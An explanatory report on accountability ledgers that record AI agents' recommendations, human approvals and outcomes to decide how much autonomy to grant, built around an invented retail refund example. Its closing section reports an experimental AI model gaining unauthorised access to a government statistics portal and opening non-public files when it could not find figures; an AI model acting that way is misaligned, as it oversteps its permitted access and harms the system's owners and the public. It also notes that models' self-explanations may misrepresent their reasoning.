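# Feedback and accountability ledgers for AI agents: using recorded recommendations and outcomes to decide how much autonomy to grant

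## What an agent ledger is and what it records

An agent ledger is a lasting record that links each recommendation or action of an AI agent to the decision a person made about it, what happened afterwards and the people responsible. An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models that uses tools to do things such as look up an order, edit a file or pay a bill. The main purpose of a ledger is to help someone decide whether an agent may act without human checks after months in which people have checked every recommendation it made. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use data on an agent's demonstrated performance, which a ledger would supply, when they decide whether to relax approval requirements.

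In this invented example, a retailer has an agent for refund claims under $50. The agent reads the claim and the order, then recommends paying or refusing. A clerk reviews every recommendation and makes the payment or sends the refusal. In three months, the agent has made 1,000 recommendations. Clerks corrected 30 of them, either by changing or rejecting them, and carried out the other 970 unchanged, of which 770 were payments and 200 were refusals. The manager wants to know whether the agent may now settle these claims alone.

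### Levels of autonomy

An agent that only recommends leaves the action to a person. An agent that acts with approval prepares the action, such as a payment or a file change, and waits for a person to approve it. An agent that acts unattended doesn't wait for approval, though people may review the result afterwards. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an account of a platform for scientific computing, uses nearly the same three levels, called assist, approve and autopilot. Coding agents on that platform work at the approve level by default, and its developers have not yet moved any class of action to autopilot.

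Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, draw a finer scale. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and they name five levels after the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help with parts of it. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant provides preferences and expert knowledge when the agent asks, while the agent plans and executes most of the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The retailer's clerks are closest to operators today, since the agent takes no action itself. If the manager says yes, they become something close to observers.

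Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each step, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. A good record is therefore evidence of how well an agent does one job, but somebody still has to decide how much autonomy to grant based on that evidence.

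*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives two ExxonMobil systems separate ratings for what they can do and what the company permits. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. The paper rates it as able to run whole workflows from a stated goal, but a person must approve its consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other reads field reports and engineering drawings for oilfield engineers. It could take supervised actions, but the company lets it only advise, partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Both reasons concern how much harm a mistake could do and whether it could be reversed, which an error count does not measure.

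The separation is harder to maintain than Feng and colleagues suggest. Their proposal for evaluating autonomy runs an agent on a set of tasks without help, then with increasing help, and assigns the level at which the agent first reaches a passing score. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its ability. Zheng and colleagues object that the five roles come without a method for assessing capability or weighing consequences. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) adds that scales of this kind describe the levels but omit the conditions for moving between them. A ledger's record of recommendations and outcomes can inform those conditions.

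An agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different actions. On the PegasusAI platform, an agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking but must ask before it submits a job. The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security teams, sets separate levels for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. According to the guide, an agent's authority increases most when a person stops approving each action, which is the change the refund manager is considering.

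### Activity logs, decision records and ledgers

Most business software already keeps an activity log of which user or program did what, when, and whether the action went through. The EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reviews the Act and other rules, none of which prescribes a data format. For a refund, the log might show that the agent looked up an order at 10.42 and submitted a recommendation at 10.43, and that a clerk's account released $34 at 10.51, but not why the retailer paid.

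A decision record adds the reasons for a decision and the material behind them. In a hiring example from TechTarget's *AI decision trails are the new audit trail*, a log can show that a recruiter moved a candidate forward. To judge that decision, an employer would also need to know what the candidate said, what the software's summary left out, and what the recruiter checked before relying on it. The article lists what such a record contains, from the available evidence to the policy that applied and the person who owned the final decision. The list doesn't include the outcome, so a record can meet this standard before anyone knows whether the decision was right.

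A ledger also records the result. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks banks, hospitals and other users of AI to record who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it, and what the outcome was. Once staff match outcomes to decisions and group the entries by type of task, they can count how many recommendations the agent made, how many a reviewer corrected, and how many payments turned out wrong. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes a control that checks an agent's commands before they run and keeps a "trust ledger" with a separate history for each resource and class of action.

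The vocabulary is not settled. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), for example, uses "decision journal" for a record of an agent's context, sources and actions, together with human approvals and overrides. Organisations may also keep a register of what each agent is permitted to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes an authorisation record for each deployed agent and compares the process to taking on a new employee. A ledger differs from such a register because it holds the cases that could justify the permissions.

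### The fields of an entry

The invented entry below comes from the refund ledger. Its fields are listed in the order staff and software fill them in. Day 0 is the day of the claim.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Case and task class | Claim for a cracked kettle, $34; class: refund claims under $50 |
| Configuration | Model version; instructions, version 7; tools for reading orders and photographs; no access to payments |
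| Evidence used | Order, delivery scan, customer's photograph |
| Recommendation and stated confidence | Pay $34; 92% |
| Policy in force | Refund policy, version 3: damaged goods, up to 30 days after delivery |
| What the reviewer saw and decided | Agent's summary, photograph and recommendation; accepted after 40 seconds |
| What the retailer executed | $34 to the customer's card, day 0 |
| Outcome and date | Day 40: no complaint and no bank dispute; staff mark the payment correct |
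| Later revisions | Day 58: staff find the same photograph in another customer's claim and mark the payment wrong |

The task class determines which total the entry counts towards. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, graded by consequence and by how hard they are to undo. It treats recommending as fully reversible and moving funds as irreversible. Under that scheme, the refund agent would change class when it started paying claims itself, although its judgement of the claims would be the same. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, holds that evidence should not transfer between classes of action. Taken strictly, this would make the 1,000 recommendations worthless to the manager. It seems more reasonable to treat them as good evidence about which claims the agent would pay, but no evidence about whether it would send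 the money to the right card, and only once. To test payment, the retailer would need a period in which the agent operates the payment tool and a clerk approves each payment.

The configuration is the model version, instructions, tools and permissions that make up the agent. If the retailer doesn't record it, nobody can later tell whether the 1,000 entries describe one agent or three. Solozobov's schema, a field-by-field template for recording automated decisions, stores a hash of the configuration. The hash is a short code computed from the settings, and it changes if any setting changes.

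The ledger needs to record the source and version of each piece of evidence, since an order record may change after the agent has read it. Solozobov recommends hashes here too, for any input that contains personal data, to protect the customer and let an auditor confirm that nobody has swapped the file. But an auditor can't tell from the hash of a photograph whether a kettle was cracked, so the retailer would have to keep the photograph itself, at least until the outcome is reasonably certain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the same tension, asking for records "tamper-evident enough for audit and minimal enough for privacy".

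The ledger has to record the agent's recommendation before anyone reviews it, and keep that entry unaltered. If a clerk changes $34 to $20 and the system keeps only the $20, there is no record of the correction. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes a decision document with scores from before and after the review, plus a separate entry for every human edit. The ledger should record the agent's stated confidence at the same time as the recommendation, so that staff can compare it with results later. Solozobov accepts that for neural networks his schema records the authority under which the system produced its output, but not the reasoning inside the model.

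Each entry needs the date or version number of the policy that applied, because the right answer depends on that policy. A refund 35 days after delivery is a mistake under a 30-day rule but correct under a 60-day one. Without the date or version number, a retailer that changed its rule halfway through the quarter would score half of its entries against the wrong rule.

The clerk who accepted the kettle claim saw a summary and a photograph but not the delivery scan, so the acceptance does not count as a check of the scan. Solozobov's schema has fields for the reviewer's role, the reasons for an override and the time between the system's output and the human action, but none for what the reviewer saw. Both his schema and *Contestable Agents* require a reason when a person intervenes. Acceptances matter just as much as interventions in deciding how much autonomy to grant, because they make up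 970 of the retailer's 1,000 entries. Each needs at least a recorded reviewer and time.

The retailer's systems may not carry out a reviewer's decision correctly. For example, a payment can fail or go out twice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore adds to each record a report from every enforcement component on whether it carried out its instruction. In a worked example in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), an auditing agent checks afterwards that the human approval came before the action.

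All the fields so far take a few minutes to fill, but the outcome can take weeks, which is a problem for a record that nobody should be able to rewrite. Solozobov's solution is to seal each record at the time of the decision. The sealed record contains a hash of its own contents and the hash of the previous record, so a later alteration breaks the chain. Later facts go into new records that refer back to the original. The kettle claim would then consist of a sealed decision and two additions, and an auditor could see that staff had counted the payment as correct for eighteen days before changing the verdict. *Contestable Agents* leaves this kind of protection to real deployments, which would need database permissions that allow additions but forbid changes and deletions.

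Full entries take up storage and processing time, so Solozobov proposes three tiers of detail, with complete records for high-stakes decisions and lightweight ones for the rest. A lightweight record keeps the type of decision, the output, the time and whether a person overrode the system, but it can omit the inputs and the model's confidence. This is sensible for auditing serious incidents but less suitable for a ledger used to grant autonomy, because organisations are most likely to consider autonomy for routine, low-stakes decisions, which would have the thinnest records. Solozobov evaluates the schema's coverage and engineering by comparing it with existing formats and estimating from published benchmarks whether tamper-evident storage could keep up with it. He does not evaluate whether such records help managers make better decisions about agents.

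### Declined and escalated cases

If the retailer recorded only the recommendations that clerks carried out, its ledger would hold 970 entries and no corrections. A record drawn from the payment system would also lack the 200 refusals, including every customer the retailer wrongly turned away on the agent's advice. The 30 corrections are informative only as a share of all 1,000 recommendations, which is a correction rate of 3%. This rate measures how often clerks disagreed with the agent, and some of the recommendations they accepted may have been wrong.

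Several designs guard against such gaps by writing the entry before anyone knows whether the action will go ahead. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), every action an agent proposes passes through a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint can make three decisions, one of which is to send the action to a person, and every decision is recorded whether or not the action proceeds. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* also records cases where the system altered a proposed action or passed it to a human, because a record of outcomes alone would miss them.

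Escalated cases, in which the agent hands the matter to a person without recommending anything, can also distort the correction rate, though less obviously. Suppose another retailer's agent receives 1,000 claims, escalates 400 and makes recommendations on the other 600, of which clerks correct 6. Its correction rate is 1%, against 3% for the first agent, but that rate excludes the 40% of claims it left to the clerks, quite possibly the hardest ones. A manager who doesn't see the number of escalations might well promote the second agent before the first, and then widen its instructions so that it escalates less. The agent would then start to decide kinds of claims on which it has no record.

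## Who answers for a recommendation, and who keeps the record

An approval system may record only one name for each decision, under "approved by". The retailer paid the $34 claim for the cracked kettle and later found that the claim was wrong. The name on that decision is the clerk who accepted the agent's recommendation. The clerk didn't write the agent's instructions, choose its tools or decide that one photograph was enough proof of damage. But if the ledger names nobody else, the clerk is the only person anyone can question about the payment.

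### Five responsibilities behind one approval

The refund involves at least five responsibilities. The table shows who holds each one at the invented retailer and describes a version of events in which that person or team would be at fault.

| Responsibility | Holder | At fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring the agent | Software team | The team knew that customers reuse photographs but gave the agent no way to compare them across claims |
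| Approving the recommendation | Clerk | The photograph plainly showed an undamaged kettle |
| Executing the decision | Clerk, using the payment system | The clerk paid the wrong card, or paid twice |
| Owning the task class | Refund manager | The manager knew of earlier copied photographs and still let one photograph count as proof |
| Authorising the promotion | Refund manager | The agent had paid unattended, and the manager had promoted it without checking how it handled copied photographs |

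The error in the ledger entry was accepting a photograph that also appeared in another customer's claim. The clerk couldn't see other customers' claims, so he or she couldn't have found the copy. The payment itself was correct, since the money went to the right card and was sent only once. Nobody had given the agent more autonomy, because it was still only making recommendations. That leaves the software team and the refund manager to answer for the error, but neither would be listed in an "approved by" field.

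The division of responsibility affects how a retailer fixes the problem as well as whom it blames. A retailer that holds the clerk responsible will probably retrain its clerks, and they will miss the next copied photograph too. If it traces the error to the configuration instead, it can add a tool that compares photographs.

The refund manager is the named owner here, meaning the person or office that answers for an agent's authority in a task class. An opinion article in Observer similarly recommends naming a person for each deployed system who can change it or shut it down, and who answers for it as a manager answers for a team, without reading every message. The power to shut it down is essential, since an owner without it is no better placed than the clerk. However, a single owner for a whole system may be too coarse for a ledger. If the same agent handled refunds and account closures,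 the retailer would grant authority for each separately and would need to know who had answered for each.

SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* adds levels of responsibility above the manager. It distinguishes the person who owns an agent's daily behaviour from the executive or board member responsible for how the company governs agents, and it treats legal accountability separately. The board is only remotely responsible for a $34 refund, but its responsibility is more direct if the company has given agents more autonomy in fifty task classes and nobody has asked whether the managers had good evidence for doing so.

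### The reviewer as crumple zone

Naming the reviewer can make accountability worse. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame an accident on the nearest human operator, even when the operator had little control over the automated system. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

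One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a relief valve to close. The valve had stuck open, but the operators took the dark light to mean it had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on them, although the panel showed only that the system had sent the signal. The refund clerk is in a similar position when the agent reports in its summary that the delivery scan matches the claim, but the screen doesn't show the scan.

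It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a recommendation only if they have enough time to check it, the information that would reveal a mistake, and the power to refuse it. A clerk with 600 claims in an eight-hour shift would have 48 seconds for each, including the time to make the payment. Whether the clerk has enough information depends on the error. The clerk could have caught a photograph of the wrong product, but not a copied photograph.

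The power to refuse a recommendation can be weaker than it looks when only overrides need a reason, as in Solozobov's schema and *Contestable Agents*, because agreeing is easier. A target for claims cleared per hour would add to the pressure to agree. Asking for a short reason on a random sample of acceptances would reduce the imbalance without slowing every claim.

Elish's argument doesn't excuse every reviewer. If the photograph shows a toaster and the claim is for a kettle, a clerk who had a minute to look should answer for accepting the claim. The ledger can help show whether a clerk was at fault, and can also protect the clerk, if it records what was on the screen, how long the clerk had and whether the clerk could refuse.

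### Whether accountability makes people check

Another reason an organisation might name reviewers is that people may check more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions. Psychologists have tested this as a remedy for automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for other information.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured the bias with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events, and students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended a response that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the bad advice an average of 3.92 times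 out of six, and 23% followed it every time. The aid still helped overall. Students with it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested accountability on a similar simulated flight task. They told groups of students that they would have to justify different parts of their performance. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed bad advice less often than students who did not expect to justify anything. Accountability for speed of response, or for keeping a marker on a moving target, brought no comparable benefit. If a retailer puts a clerk's name on every approval but assesses the clerk on claims cleared per hour, this experiment gives no reason to expect that kind of accountability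 to help.

Later work partly supports the result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable.

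Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments. That correlation may only mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments.

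*Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on hiring software, compared telling people that they were responsible for a decision with warning them that the system made errors. In the first task, the control group averaged 12.5 clicks on pages with further detail, the responsibility group 14.5 and the warned group 22.1. With about 30 people in each group and wide variation within groups, the two-click difference between the responsibility and control groups could easily be due to chance. The warning looks more promising, although the warned group also spent less time on the main pages.

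Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that earlier experiments had a researcher present as an authority figure, and that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. He had 40 people play a computer simulation with no such figure in the room. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in the resources they shared and in both the player's and the automated partner's scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The instructions given to the two groups differed in more than accountability, so even the positive results are hard to interpret.

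Holding students accountable for accuracy probably makes them check better in short experiments. None of these experiments followed people through months of routine claims, when reviewers may stop checking, so the retailer can't treat a clerk's name in the ledger as proof that the clerk checked the claim.

### How a ledger becomes tamper-evident

People who answer for a record may have a reason to change it. The software team might want to show that its agent works, and the manager might want the savings from promoting it. A tamper-evident ledger lets an auditor detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them. Solozobov's chain of hashes is the core of the method, and a full version has four steps.

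1. The software writes each entry in a fixed format, with the fields in the same order and the same spacing. Otherwise, two copies with the same content could produce different hashes.
2. It computes a hash, also called a digest, from the entry together with the digest of the previous entry. In symbols, *dₙ = H(eₙ, dₙ₋₁)*, where *eₙ* is the entry, *H* is the hash function and *dₙ₋₁* links the entry to everything before it.
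3. A separate service signs the digest with a private key that the agent doesn't hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce a valid one without the private key.
4. At intervals, the service sends the latest digest to an outside party, such as a timestamping service, whose copy the retailer can't edit. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* calls this anchoring.

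Suppose somebody at the invented retailer changes entry 412 from "rejected" to "accepted", so the agent appears to have 29 corrections instead of 30. The entry no longer matches its digest. To hide the change, the person can recompute the digests of entries 412 to 1,000 in a moment, but would also need 589 new signatures. If the agent or the software team holds the key, those signatures are easy to produce, and only the outside copy would expose the change. The outside copy would also reveal the deletion of the latest entries, because a chain with its end missing is still consistent.

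The retailer could anchor every entry separately or combine a day's digests into one. According to *An Evidence Model*, batching costs less and reveals less about the retailer's activity, but it records the time less exactly. If the retailer anchors once a day, a clerk could make a decision in the morning and invent the reasons in the afternoon, and the proof would still be valid.

These steps show that nobody has altered an entry since its digest went to the outside party, but not that the entry was true. If the agent reports that it examined a photograph it never opened, the retailer will have an unaltered record of a false report. *An Evidence Model*, a conceptual paper that doesn't test a working system, separates the claims that each mechanism can support. A signature shows which key someone used, but not whether the signer was honest or had authority. A recorded approval shows that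 someone registered a decision under a certain policy, but not that the person understood the consequences.

The ledger should take as many fields as possible from the systems around the agent. The order system can record which files the agent opened, and the payment system can record what it paid. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. The *Observer* article notes that when a model is asked why it gave an answer, it will produce a plausible account that may misrepresent what led to the answer.

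A tamper-evident ledger can also be incomplete, because a hash can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *An Evidence Model* proposes measuring coverage as *C = M / N*, where *N* is the number of events that should have produced an entry and *M* is the number that did. The retailer has to take *N* from an independent source, such as the claims system, because a count taken from the ledger would omit the missing entries too. If the claims system showed that the agent had made 1,020 recommendations and the ledger held 1,000, coverage would be 98%. Even then, if clerks had corrected all 20 missing recommendations, the true correction rate would be 4.9% instead of the 3% calculated from the ledger.

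Someone other than the people who run the agent should therefore keep the ledger. *An Evidence Model* puts the agent's operation, the production of evidence and the audit under separate control, and suggests separate keys, read-only observers or outside audit services for small organisations. It also notes that the same problem can arise with the auditor. If the retailer uses another AI agent to audit the ledger, a faulty auditor could issue a finding that is signed and anchored but wrong. The paper recommends that people regularly compare a sample of the auditor's findings with the underlying records. The retailer's finance department could reasonably keep the refund ledger, since it already reconciles payments and gains nothing when the agent looks good.

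### Records split between organisations

The retailer holds only some of the evidence about the kettle. The delivery company has the scan, the model's developer may have records of the model's output, and a payment company has the transfer. *Observer* describes a longer, hypothetical chain in healthcare, where one agent helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a pharmacy's agent checks it and a drone delivers the wrong medicine. Each organisation may have a log of its own part, but none has recorded what passed between them.

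In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can impose a single record. Where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, none can impose one alone. On the open internet, no central authority can require the other party to keep a record.

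Organisations that can agree on rules can partly solve this by using the same identifier for the case everywhere and having both sides record a digest at each handoff. The delivery company would store a digest of the scan it sent, and the retailer would store one of the scan it received. Matching digests would show that the file arrived unchanged, so in a later dispute the companies could focus on whether the scan was wrong or the agent misread it. Neither company would have to open its whole ledger to the other.

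The companies may not want a record that traces a handoff, since it also shows who made the mistake. The *Observer* article argues that such incentives are a larger obstacle than engineering. It predicts that large buyers will demand these records in their contracts before regulators do, and cites the precedent of aircraft maintenance records, which it says insurers and buyers required. A retailer with one small agent has less bargaining power and may have to accept whatever logs its supplier offers.

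### Access, privacy and retention

*When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that accountability needs someone who can question a decision and require a correction, and that a log, however complete, is only evidence for that person to use. The paper examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. It found clear accounts of how agents use tools in 40 and of monitoring records in 37, but a clear way for people to challenge an action in only one. The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and companies may have procedures they don't publish, so the counts cover only what these documents disclose.

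The paper recommends giving different readers different views of the same record, connected by one identifier. At the retailer, the software team would need the agent's full sequence of steps and any errors, while the refund manager would need the current number of corrections and escalations. An auditor would need policy versions, permissions and signatures. A customer whose claim the retailer refused would need the decision, the rule behind it, the name of the responsible office and a way to appeal. Showing that customer the whole entry would be unhelpful, and in the kettle case it would reveal that another customer had submitted the same photograph.

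The ledger also contains information about the staff. The 40 seconds the clerk spent on the kettle claim can show whether reviews are becoming superficial, but a supervisor could use the same figure to compare clerks and press the slower ones to hurry. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites Chappidi and colleagues (2025), who found that record-keeping for accountability can raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. The retailer could give supervisors totals for each task class and release individual times only to investigate a specific error.

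Privacy law may require the retailer to delete a customer's data, but a chain of hashes breaks if anything in it is removed. The usual compromise is to keep names and photographs in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain. The retailer can then delete a photograph without breaking the chain. A plain hash gives little protection to short data such as a telephone number, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but the result may still count as personal data under EU law.

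How long to keep an entry depends partly on its use. The retailer discovered the copied photograph on day 58, so a ledger that deleted its evidence after 30 days would still count the kettle payment as correct. If the manager promotes the agent, the retailer should keep the entries that justified the decision for at least as long as the promotion lasts. After that, it could delete the photographs and keep the task class, configuration, decision and outcome, which would preserve the totals with much less personal data.

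### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name, while deployers use it in their work. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically over their lifetime. Providers, under Article 19, and deployers, under Article 26, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Neither duty by itself requires a company to obtain a supplier's records.

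Article 14, on human oversight, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These are close to the conditions for holding someone fairly responsible, but Article 26 doesn't mention time, so a deployer would have to read it into "support".

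None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The list doesn't include ordinary shop refunds, so these articles wouldn't cover the kettle agent even then.

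Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, asks organisations to make people meaningfully accountable for agents. It recommends dividing responsibilities among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users, and agreeing on responsibilities with outside suppliers. It also recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and regular checks on whether that oversight works. This guidance is closer to the five responsibilities than the AI Act is.

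Ordinary civil law already applies to agents outside the high-risk list. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, but another page on its website said he couldn't. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, which the British Columbia tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal held the company liable to the customer without having to decide which employee was at fault, which left the company free to divide the responsibility internally.

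Suppliers may share the liability. *Observer* describes a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies and Google over her son's death after months of conversation with a chatbot. In 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those against Google, which didn't operate the chatbot but allegedly contributed technology and support. The parties settled in January 2026, so the case set no precedent. The article warns businesses against relying on a supplier's promise to cover their losses, because such promises usually have a limit and don't stop customers from suing.

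Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so the tribunal could read its exact wording. A customer of the invented retailer who had no screenshot would depend on the retailer's own ledger, and so would the retailer in defending itself.

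## How recommendations are matched to outcomes and scored

To score an entry, the retailer has to find out what happened after the decision and match it to the right recommendation. In the invented refund ledger, staff marked the $34 kettle payment correct on day 40 and wrong on day 58. They didn't base either verdict on the clerk's approval on day 0, which shows only what the clerk thought before there was a result.

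The retailer matches recommendations to outcomes mainly through identifiers. A customer who appeals will quote a claim number, but a bank dispute arrives with a transaction number, so each ledger entry needs both. The retailer should also score the agent's recommendation separately from the final decision. If the agent recommends a $34 refund, the clerk cuts it to $20 and an appeal restores the $34, then the agent was right and the clerk was wrong. An entry with no evidence yet should stay pending, because counting it as correct would give the agent credit for any errors that nobody has found.

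### Kinds of evidence about an outcome

| Evidence | Invented refund example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Software checks that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid | Any error nobody wrote a test for, such as a copied photograph |
| Later reversal | Staff reopen a refused claim and pay it | Errors nobody went back to; some reversals are goodwill and don't show an error |
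| Complaint or appeal | A refused customer asks for a second decision | Customers who give up, and customers who gained from the error |
| Measured result | No bank dispute within 40 days | The result that matters, if the measure only approximates it |
| Independent adjudication | A second employee judges the claim from the original evidence | Facts that aren't in the file |

Complaints are biased evidence. A customer who was refused a refund for a cracked kettle has a reason to complain, but one who received $34 for an undamaged kettle doesn't. If the retailer relied on complaints alone, it would mostly find claims that were wrongly refused, and an agent that paid every claim would have an excellent record.

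Measured results are easy to collect but are often only proxies. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes the outcome an organisation cares about from the proxy it records, such as re-arrest as a measure of reoffending. The absence of a bank dispute is a poor proxy for the validity of a refund claim, because customers dispute charges and have no reason to dispute refunds.

Adjudication is usually the most accurate method and costs the most. The adjudicator should work from the photograph and the delivery scan, without seeing the agent's summary, the agent's recommendation or the clerk's decision. Some files will contain too little evidence to decide the claim, and staff should record those claims as undecidable instead of guessing.

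### Outcomes of the option not chosen

Many decisions prevent the evidence needed to judge them from being collected. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from a microlending company he advised. The company wanted to know whether software would have made better decisions on past applications than its loan officers had. Repayment records showed which decision was right when an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved.

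Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail, where the court never learns whether a defendant the judge kept in jail would have returned for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same problem well beyond criminal justice, especially in decisions that screen people in or out.

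Refund recommendations are easier to score than loan recommendations because an adjudicator can often establish the facts later, whichever way the decision went. If a customer requests a refund for a cracked kettle, the kettle was either cracked or intact before anyone decided the claim. If a lender refuses a loan, nobody can discover whether the borrower would have repaid it.

The invented retailer refused 200 claims on the agent's advice. Customers appealed 20 of the refusals, and staff overturned 8. If the retailer assumes that every refusal customers did not appeal was correct, it calculates an error rate of 4% (8 of 200). To test the assumption, it picks 50 of the 180 unappealed refusals at random and has an adjudicator examine them. The adjudicator finds that 5 of the 50, or 10%, were wrong, which implies about 18 wrong refusals among the 180. Adding the 8 overturned on appeal gives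 26 of 200, or 13%, more than three times the first estimate.

The same figure can be calculated with weights. Each unappealed refusal had a 50 in 180 chance of being audited, so each audited one represents 180/50 = 3.6 refusals, and the five errors count as 18. Staff reviewed every appeal, so each error found there counts once. Weighting errors by the inverse of the chance of selection lets the retailer audit some claims at a higher rate than others. For example, it could audit half of the refusals in which the agent had low confidence, counting each error as 2, and a tenth of the rest, counting each error as 10. The 13% is still a rough estimate because the retailer audited only 50 cases.

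Weighting can't correct every incomplete record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single estimate only by assuming that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. A random audit meets both assumptions by design, but records of past decisions often don't. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections often fail even when the record contains every relevant fact. For instance, if clerks had always refused claims without a photograph, the retailer would have no paid claims of that kind to weight more heavily.

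Auditing 50 claims at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours of staff time, and the auditor may have to ask customers for evidence weeks after the event. An audit can't show a lender whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The lender could approve a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse, and pay for the defaults. A court could hardly release defendants at random, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges instead. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants released by a lenient judge and removes those the algorithm rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares the behavior of the remaining defendants with that of the defendants the stricter judge released. The method depends on the judges having received similar cases.

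Shadow mode avoids the risk of acting on an untested agent's recommendations. The agent runs on real claims while clerks decide without seeing its recommendations, so every claim gets two independent opinions. As D'Amour points out, a company can also run software on old cases, which a loan officer couldn't decide again as if for the first time. The retailer sees the results of the agent's choices only where the clerk made the same choice, so disagreements still need an adjudicator. The retailer also pays for the agent without saving any clerk time. Shadow mode can't reveal mistakes in carrying out payments, because the agent makes no payments.

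### Outcomes that arrive late

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), it had trouble finding the figures, so it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened files that weren't public.

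Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The access took place early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. The company began that review after a separate July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, and the agency's staff found the email the next day.

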